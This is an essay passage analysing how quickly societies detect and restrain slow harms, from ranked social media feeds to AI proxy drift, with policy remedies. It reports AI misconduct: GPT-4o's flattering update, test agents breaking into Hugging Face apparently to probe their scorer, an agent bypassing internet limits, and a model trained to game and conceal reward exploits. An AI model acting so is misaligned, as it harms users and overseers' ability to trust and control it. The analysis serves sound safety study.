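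The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the respondent's own. They promised to do this if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students. This time, the average user was willing to pay $24 for the deactivation on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for it.

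The harm of being left out is the sum of the two answers. TikTok's existence makes the average user in the sample $24 worse off, and quitting alone would make them another $55 worse off, leaving them $79 worse off than if nobody used TikTok. The same sum for Instagram is $53. Students most often said they stayed for fear of missing out.

The result could reflect a general dislike of technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, but students valued having those on the market. The sample is a bigger weakness, because only 57% of the people who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may be unusually ready to give up social media. Students also couldn't be sure that a mass deactivation would happen, although those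 with more confidence that it would happen disliked Instagram's existence more.

Even if well under half of users are trapped, they would not show up in the company's figures, because a student who wishes TikTok didn't exist opens it as often as one who loves it. A more cautious platform could not free them by offering a gentler feed, because their friends would still be on TikTok. This is competitive lock-in among customers, and only a rule that moves many of them at once would release them.

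### Courts and age limits

American states tried to impose such a rule through the courts. In 2023 they sued Meta, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to make children use them compulsively and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta agreed to settle eight days after the trial opened on 18 August 2026. It will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and over $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal. Tech Policy Press reports that only $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed. Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

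The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the terms, which needed a judge's approval. Users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6am unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also hide like counts from them, offer them a feed without personalised ranking and accept an independent auditor. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that a court order would make these changes binding, whereas Meta could abandon a company policy at any time.

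Some of the terms, including about $5 billion of the money, depend on whether other large platforms accept similar limits. If they do, the daily allowance drops to one hour and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to follow and conceded that "we cannot do it alone", because teenagers who meet a limit on one app move to another. Meta had a commercial reason to ask, but the claim is plausible. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a research letter in *JAMA*, an American medical journal, that used phone records from 1,803 young Android users. A two-hour limit on Meta's apps alone would have affected 7.7% of them, while the same limit across five platforms would have affected 63.1%. The letter's lead author and a co-author have appeared as expert witnesses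 in social media lawsuits, so they have a stake in the issue, but the basic arithmetic is simple, since Meta's apps took up only about a fifth of the time these teenagers spent on social media.

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed outside it by restricting trade with them. The Meta settlement penalises TikTok for staying out only by giving the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to sue it. In mid-November Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, said that Roblox, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube "are next" (Schatz, *Connecticut AG*). By then, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (Aaro, 2026) reported, nearly every state attorney general had urged Congress to pass a law. A law could bind every platform without waiting for each to lose or settle a case.

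Individual lawsuits have put pressure on several companies at once but have resolved fewer questions. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all settled before a second trial could open in November. Settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), though it may also get victims paid sooner.

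The courts acted while scientists still disagreed. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population, though it accepted that some adolescents could be harmed. The states only had to persuade a court that Meta had broken the law. Fortune (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge ruled in August that the company had created a public nuisance similar to air pollution. Courts can therefore hold a company responsible before scientists agree, much as the 1976 US court ruling on leaded petrol let regulators act on risk before harm was proven.

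Other governments have set age limits. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025 and was the first of its kind. TechRadar's *Greece passes under-15 social media ban* reports that Greece's ban for under-15s will start on 1 January 2027 and that Britain plans one for under-16s from spring 2027. France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban in August 2026 because it restricted free expression. Andorra set a minimum age of 16 on 26 November, according to Biometric Update's *Andorra sets 16 years as minimum age* (2026). Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, found that governments more often favour rules on how companies design their products than bans.

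These countries copied each other without a treaty. Engadget's *Greece enacts social media ban for kids under 15* reports that Greece's digital minister said it would have been easy to "wait for the perfect European law". Greece could go first because keeping its own children off TikTok doesn't make it poorer or weaker than its neighbours. A state that restrained its AI developers could end up poorer or weaker than states that didn't.

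Harm may also continue after a rule takes effect. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* summarises the Australian regulator's evaluation of the ban's first three months. The share of under-16s with accounts fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% still used social media in some way, compared with 85.9% before the ban. About half of those who still had an account reported never having to prove their age.

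### The flattering update

OpenAI withdrew a faulty version of ChatGPT within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. After watching users' reactions over the weekend, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

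OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately.

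The company's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests gave good results, but none measured flattery. A small group of users tried the update and appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over behavioural problems even if the usual figures looked good.

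The sequence is a small example of proxy drift, and people corrected it quickly under conditions that would not hold if the drift were slow. Users could compare the chatbot with the version they had used a week earlier. OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it without anyone's permission. It also lost little by doing so, since no rival was gaining customers by flattering them more.

The jump in flattery was noticeable compared with the week before, but a slower rise might not have been. Suppose users would notice a rise of ten percentage points in the share of flattering answers in one update, but not a rise of two. Five two-point updates would produce the same chatbot without any complaints, and withdrawing the last one would undo only a fifth of the change. The rollback also restored a model that was itself prone to flattery. Cheng and colleagues later found that leading chatbots,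 including GPT-4o, approved of users' conduct far more often than people did.

Some customers even opposed correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It had other reasons to restore the old model, since people had built work around it. But a firm that makes its product less agreeable can expect complaints from the users who depend most on the product's approval.

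### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. They concluded that about 700 agents had joined in and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the software that scored their test worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

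The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). Explaining why the agents behaved this way is taking longer. METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it and, The Decoder reports, expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

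Other break-ins took longer to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). So even a sudden, traceable harm can take about three months to become public.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic, which in February had dropped its unconditional promise to pause, suspended outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training for several weeks.

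OpenAI halted some of its work again in September 2026. An agent in training had bypassed limits on its internet access on 20 September, and within days the company said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer (September 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These decisions were costly and count against the view that competition already makes any pause impossible.

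### A common rule or separate decisions?

Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and none made its pause depend on what the others did. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. During OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, September 2026), and Google announced one on 30 September, according to *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (9to5Google, September 2026).

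In an open essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that he agreed (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

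The promises that companies matched were to allow inspection by outside evaluators. A developer gives up some secrecy and staff time to admit them, but it can still race. If it slows down, it loses market share unless its rivals slow down too, and industry leaders had offered each other only general support for slowing down together.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, NDTV Profit (September 2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. A company that withdrew might be embarrassed, but it would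 not lose access to customers, chips or capital.

The government next turned to who would be in charge, and on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, October 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). In the November interview about social media, Tong also mentioned an open inquiry into OpenAI and said that the states would lead in regulating AI. The states' cases against Meta also began with an investigation, years before the settlement. New York has a binding law on the most advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the state completed it before the July break-in, so it can't count as a response (Mondaq, April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*).

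### Comparing the delays

The table compares the three cases. The dates for ranked feeds are the least certain, because the ranking changed gradually and people blame it for several harms.

| Stage | Ranked feeds | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2009 | 24 April 2025 | 11 July 2026 |
| Detection | by 2019 inside Facebook, 2021 in public | by 27 April | by 16 July |
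| Agreed cause | still disputed | OpenAI's explanation, 2 May | OpenAI's agents identified 20 July; reasons still under study in August |
| First major restraint | December 2025, Australia's age limit | 27 April | pause in training, announced 18 August |
| Does it bind rivals? | yes, within Australia | no | no |

It took about 16 years to restrain ranked feeds by law, three days to begin correcting the chatbot and just over five weeks to announce a pause after the break-in. This fits the idea that people respond quickly to sudden harm with an obvious source and slowly to diffuse harm. But the cost of correction also differed. OpenAI could restore an old chatbot almost for free, whereas Meta makes its money from the time people spend on its feeds. Even if ranked feeds had harmed teenagers overnight, Meta would have had more to lose by correcting them than OpenAI did. We can't separate the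 effect of visibility from the effect of cost with only three cases.

The response delay ends only with a binding restraint, so despite the fast responses, it has not ended for the chatbot or the break-in. OpenAI acted quickly because it controlled the product that had gone wrong, but that control doesn't help when restraint has to cover firms that have had no accident of their own. Only the slow case has produced rules that bind several competitors. Those rules cover children's access to feeds and have little effect on how companies rank posts for adults.

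### Do dramatic incidents hide gradual damage?

The break-in is weak evidence of how people would respond to slow drift, even though the agents were pursuing a proxy, a passing score. Hugging Face noticed because they crossed a boundary that companies guard and courts recognise. If the agents had found a harmless-looking way to fool the scorer without leaving OpenAI's systems, there would have been no outside victim, and OpenAI might have recorded an improvement. Events like this reveal proxy-seeking that breaks existing rules, but the drift Christiano describes mostly stays within them.

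Incidents might even make slow damage harder to address. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that visible crises use up the money, expertise and attention that institutions need for gradual problems, until they have no one left who could work on those problems. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These dates depend on untested assumptions, so they are not forecasts.

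Leaded petrol is better evidence that a response to visible harm can leave a less visible harm in place. The refinery deaths of 1924 halted sales within months, but officials treated them largely as a matter of factory safety, and the public's far larger exposure went on for decades. The quick response to the deaths made it look as though the product's dangers had been dealt with.

On the other hand, different institutions can focus on different harms. Meta's settlement with the states and the METR investigation both became public on 26 August 2026. State lawyers had spent years on teenagers' use of social media, and the break-in did not distract them. A frightening incident can also prompt people to fund tools that would help with slower harm. One of the METR investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and perhaps the last one, which is a reason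 to act while it still has people's attention.

If the new auditors and evaluators check only whether agents stay inside their test environments, they could approve a chatbot that is slowly making its users worse at judging their own conduct, and they would have approved the GPT-4o update.

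## Which features of AI deployment set the timing, and can they be changed?

The way a company deploys an AI system partly determines how soon an auditor could find slow damage, since launching to everyone at once leaves no comparison group. It also affects how long people can still reverse the deployment. A feature that makes harm visible sooner may also bring lock-in sooner.

| Feature | Effect on visibility delay | Effect on time to lock-in | Evidence |
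|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption | shorter while harm builds up, longer once few non-users remain | shorter | business use in 2026 is wide but mostly shallow |
| Few suppliers or shared models | shorter for sudden failures, longer for slow ones | longer if suppliers agree on limits, shorter if no independent alternative survives | CFC producers; tests of whether models make the same mistakes |
| Harm falls on the firm using the AI | shorter | longer, because careless firms grow more slowly | Klarna's return to human staff |
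| Old version can be restored | slightly shorter, because people can compare versions | longer, until people have adapted to the new one | ChatGPT's flattering update |
| Close substitute exists | little effect | longer | unleaded petrol |
| AI can check AI | shorter where people can verify the findings | longer if repairs get cheaper, shorter if human checkers leave | experiments on finding errors |

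### Does fast adoption help or hurt?

As Clarke argued, the first warning may be fatal if change is very fast, while people may miss or ignore warnings if it is very slow. Which danger is greater depends largely on how fast institutions can respond.

Suppose that at the current pace, lock-in would come after 20 years, people would agree on the cause of the harm after 10, and a binding rule would take another 6. The rule would arrive in year 16, four years before lock-in. Now suppose AI spreads and improves twice as fast. Lock-in would come after 10 years, and because the harm would also build up faster, people would agree on its cause after 5. But the legislature would still take 6 years, so the rule would arrive in year 11, one year after lock-in.

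If L is the time to lock-in, V the visibility delay and R the response delay, all at the current pace, then correction at k times that pace comes in time only if

k < (L − V)/R

In this example the limit is 10/6, or about 1.7. At half speed, the same formula allows a response delay of 20 years. Slow change would therefore do more harm than good only if it made people so much more complacent that they took over three times as long to act. Judging by climate change, that is possible.

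Clarke suggests preparing the response in advance by building a clear and respected literature on what early warnings would look like. Molina and Rowland's theory served a similar purpose for ozone, because scientists already had a suspected cause when the hole appeared.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects will arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Better models don't remove the obstacles at the later stages. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century despite the obvious drawbacks.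 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm arises when people deploy AI, so people have many chances to intervene. They also concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

Adoption rates in 2026 surveys vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The US Census Bureau found that 24.6% of American businesses were using AI in late September and early October, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) charts the bureau's October release, in which the figure was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Goldman Sachs reported 86% among small businesses that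 had been through its training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

Most of this use is shallow. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 15% of businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

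These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that access is not the same as real use. But the two delays depend on different kinds of adoption. Deep use hastens lock-in by making firms dependent on AI, while even shallow use can leave researchers without a comparison group. If the Census figures kept rising along an S-shaped curve at last year's rate, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. That projection is rough because the Bureau has changed the wording of its question. Still, researchers could run short of non-users well before most firms depended on AI.

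There are early signs of dependence too. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 75% of small firms using AI thought limited access would hurt their profits. However, the Chamber opposes many limits on AI, and firms can lose some profit and still manage.

Use can also deepen without anyone changing their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people once had time to get used to a technology while its price fell and its quality improved, whereas companies now release new AI capabilities to everyone at once. A reply,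 *ai is not normal technology*, objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. The surveys cover only this early period, so they can't settle whether AI is like past technologies.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. This makes agreement easier, as it did with CFCs, but it also means one fault can reach many people at once.

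Sharing a supplier can make a sudden fault easier to notice. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The fault was obvious, and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. But a shared supplier makes a slow fault harder to notice. For example, if every chatbot flatters people to the same degree, that much flattery looks normal.

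Suppose, for example, that three banks each wrongly reject 10% of reliable borrowers. If their errors are unrelated, a borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects has a 99% chance of getting a loan from at least one of the others. Repaying that loan provides evidence that the first bank made a mistake. If all three banks use the same model, the borrower can't get a loan from any of them, so there is no repayment to reveal the mistake.

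Researchers call this reliance on the same system *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers choosing from the same applicants. A shared algorithm may be more accurate than either firm's own judgement, so each has a reason to adopt it. Yet the two firms can end up with worse employees overall, because they no longer make different mistakes.

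Buying models from different suppliers may not prevent them from making the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

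Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services that interpret images, speech and text, and found some cases that every service got wrong. When a service improved, it mostly improved on cases that some rival already got right. So competition may do little for the people whom all the systems fail, and those people can't show what a better system would have done for them.

### Who bears the harm?

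In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of a taxi firm that uses AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace the AI. Hanson thinks people will mostly deal with AI's problems this way as they appear, and that liability and insurance can cover harm to outsiders.

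His argument is strong where the firm that uses the AI also suffers the harm. Suppose fully optimising a proxy adds 20 percentage points to a firm's yearly growth but causes damage that would subtract 30 points if the firm bore all of it. If the firm does bear all of it, the growth advantage s is −0.1, and cautious firms gain share. If it bears half, s is 0.05, and lock-in takes about 59 years by the earlier formula. If it bears none, s is 0.2, and lock-in takes about 15 years.

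The taxi firm also has a reliable measure of failure, because stranded passengers complain, whereas flattered chatbot users seldom do. Outsiders can't claim compensation for harm they haven't noticed or can't trace, so Hanson's approach works best for the kinds of harm that already become visible quickly.

A company can keep an exact copy of an old version of its software, which is an advantage over most earlier technologies. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. But restoring an old model doesn't bring back the staff who left after its successor arrived, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In those cases, a repaired model will often be the closest substitute for going back, provided people can tell it is better.

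### Could AI find the damage itself?

Shulman objected to Christiano's story on the grounds that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo damage such as click-maximisation. In the same discussion under Christiano's essay, the commenter SoerenMind replied that such an AI might itself pursue the wrong goal when asked to help. The plan would work if people could check the AI's solutions, but SoerenMind argued that supervising AI would then be fairly easy anyway, and that these were not the cases to worry about.

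Christiano was more hopeful about catching blatant deception. He thought an AI system learning to tamper with its sensors would usually leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. Shah added that AI could improve people's reasoning, which Christiano's story assumes won't change.

Experiments show that AI can help people find errors. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticise summaries, and readers who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. However, the models sometimes detected that an answer was flawed without explaining why. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, found that a model trained to review computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported bugs that weren't there, though less often when it worked with a person.

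In a test closer to proxy drift, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded using the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Anthropic later gave the task to AI investigators. A single investigator solved it in 13% of attempts, and the rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many investigators. The researchers knew the right answer in this exercise because they had planted the flaw.

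Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. An AI auditor might therefore miss faults in another model that its own training had also produced.

Commenters on Clarke's essay disagreed about whether software is easier to examine than people. Shah thought software was much easier to interpret. Another commenter replied that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's software showed someone a post, especially if you can ask the editor. Looking inside a model reveals little about how it affects its users over several years. AI can search school or medical records for such effects far faster than people can, but only if someone has kept the records and they include people who did not use the system.

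### Keeping a comparison group

Companies can create a comparison group by releasing a product in stages and leaving a small random *holdout group* without it for years. This shortens the time needed to detect harm and attribute it to the product. Requiring every firm to release in stages also postpones lock-in. CrowdStrike promised staged updates after its 2024 failure, but stages lasting a few hours or days catch only sudden faults.

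Companies already run long experiments when they want to measure long-term effects. The music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) found that extra advertising reduced listening about three times as much as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of advertisements since 2013.

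The choice of comparison in a study can affect how soon harm is recognised, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx. In a trial reported in 2000, people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than people taking another painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx's maker, Merck, argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Merck did not withdraw Vioxx until 2004, after a trial that compared it with a placebo found the same danger. A study that compares one flattering chatbot with another could similarly leave it unclear whether a difference reflects harm from one or a benefit from the other.

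By the earlier sample-size rule, a holdout group of about 20,000 people could detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations if compared with a very large group of users. A service with 100 million users would be holding out one person in 5,000, so the lost business would be trivial. Keeping those people away from rival products would be harder. If the harm also spreads to non-users, researchers would need to withhold the service from whole schools or towns, which takes larger samples and more political will.

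They would also have to decide what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor note that widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not happened by 2025, while the effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. A study that records many outcomes, including school results and health, is more likely to detect a harm that nobody predicted. As of late 2026, none of the main AI laws in the EU, California or New York required a lasting holdout group.

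### Data, incident reports and liability

Access to companies' data helps outsiders detect damage and trace its cause, but only if the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large data set it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. The EU's Digital Services Act has the strongest access rule. Since October 2025, it has let approved researchers demand unpublished data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data. But legislators wrote the act with social media and search in mind, so it covers a chatbot only if the Commission decides that the chatbot fits one of the act's categories.

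Incident reporting helps people notice sudden or distinctive harm sooner. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects within about four years of its launch because the defects were so unusual. Heart attacks are common, so no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Harm from AI flattery and lost skill is similarly hard to attribute, since people also become stubborn or forgetful without AI.

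California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, normally within 15 days. EU law also requires makers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline in 2027. These laws mainly cover events such as deaths, major disruption or loss of control. They would have applied poorly to the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and hardly at all to a fault that made millions of people slightly worse off. Many firms would also struggle to reconstruct what happened, since 74% of the businesses using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how their employees use it.

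Liability mainly affects the time to lock-in, by making careless firms bear more of the harm and so reducing s. It has less effect when the harm is slow. A firm that discounts the future at 8% a year values a €100 million claim due in 20 years at about €21 million today, and it may expect to have closed by then. Liability can also lengthen the visibility delay if firms stop studying harms that might later come up in court, as Meta seems to have done after its internal research leaked.

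New EU product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, partly allow for slow harm. They cover software, including AI, and claimants don't have to prove negligence. The right to claim normally expires after ten years, but people whose injuries emerge slowly have 25. The rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a pupil who merely learned less would have no claim. Insurers could add pressure by charging careless firms more, but some are limiting their cover instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

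### Keeping people in practice

Maintaining human skills postpones lock-in because it makes going back easier. It also makes harm easier to detect, since a doctor who still examines patients unaided is better able to notice when the software is wrong. Aviation law has long required pilots to keep in practice. To carry passengers, an American pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

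If a few experts keep practising a skill, others can relearn it from them later. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation was much easier. It started again about a decade later out of concern that an enemy could disable the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and helped the Navy rebuild its course. Hospitals or courts could keep a few departments that work without AI, which would also serve as a comparison group for those that use it.

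Competition discourages employers from having staff practise working without AI, because they must pay for the time and may never need the skill. The EU's AI Act will require trained people to oversee high-risk systems, but those duties were not yet in force by late 2026. Even once they are, someone could know how to supervise an AI system without being able to do its job. A rule modelled on the one for pilots, requiring a minimum number of unaided cases each year, would do more to preserve that ability.

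### When information hastens collapse

Most of these measures assume that people are safer if they find out sooner. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) argues that this can be false when failure is permanent. In Kirk's model, people act on their beliefs about a system they can't observe directly. If their confidence drops below a threshold, they do something that may permanently destroy the system, such as withdrawing their money from a bank.

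Suppose depositors think there is a 70% chance that their bank is sound, and will withdraw their money if that falls below 50%. With no further news, they stay and the bank survives. If an inspector publishes a perfectly accurate report, there is a 30% chance that it is bad, in which case everyone withdraws and the bank fails. The report therefore raises the chance of collapse from zero to 30%. But if depositors had started at 40%, they would have withdrawn without a report, and an accurate one would have given the bank a 40% chance of survival. More information makes collapse more likely only if depositors start out confident enough to stay.

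Kirk wrongly concludes in one worked example that a sound bank becomes certain to fail as depositors' private information becomes almost exact. By the paper's own formula, the probability of failure goes to zero, because depositors in a sound bank hardly ever receive misleadingly bad news. The simpler argument about the threshold doesn't depend on this example.

The model fits proxy drift poorly because the permanent loss there comes from carrying on, not from reacting to bad news. It also counts any survival as success. In Kirk's second example, a colonial power prefers vague information because precise information could lead it to provoke a revolt that ends its rule, but the people of the colony might well prefer the revolt. Similarly, a company that hides the harm its chatbot does may keep its customers, but the harmful product then stays in use.

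Kirk's warning applies better to cautious firms. Suppose one AI developer publishes a study showing that its tutoring software slows some pupils' learning, while its rivals publish nothing. Schools may switch to a rival whose product is worse. If enough cautious firms lose customers this way, their disclosures bring lock-in closer. Withholding such studies would protect these firms, but it would also protect careless ones and leave pupils no better off. A rule requiring every developer to publish the same measurements on the same day would let schools compare the products before deciding which to drop.
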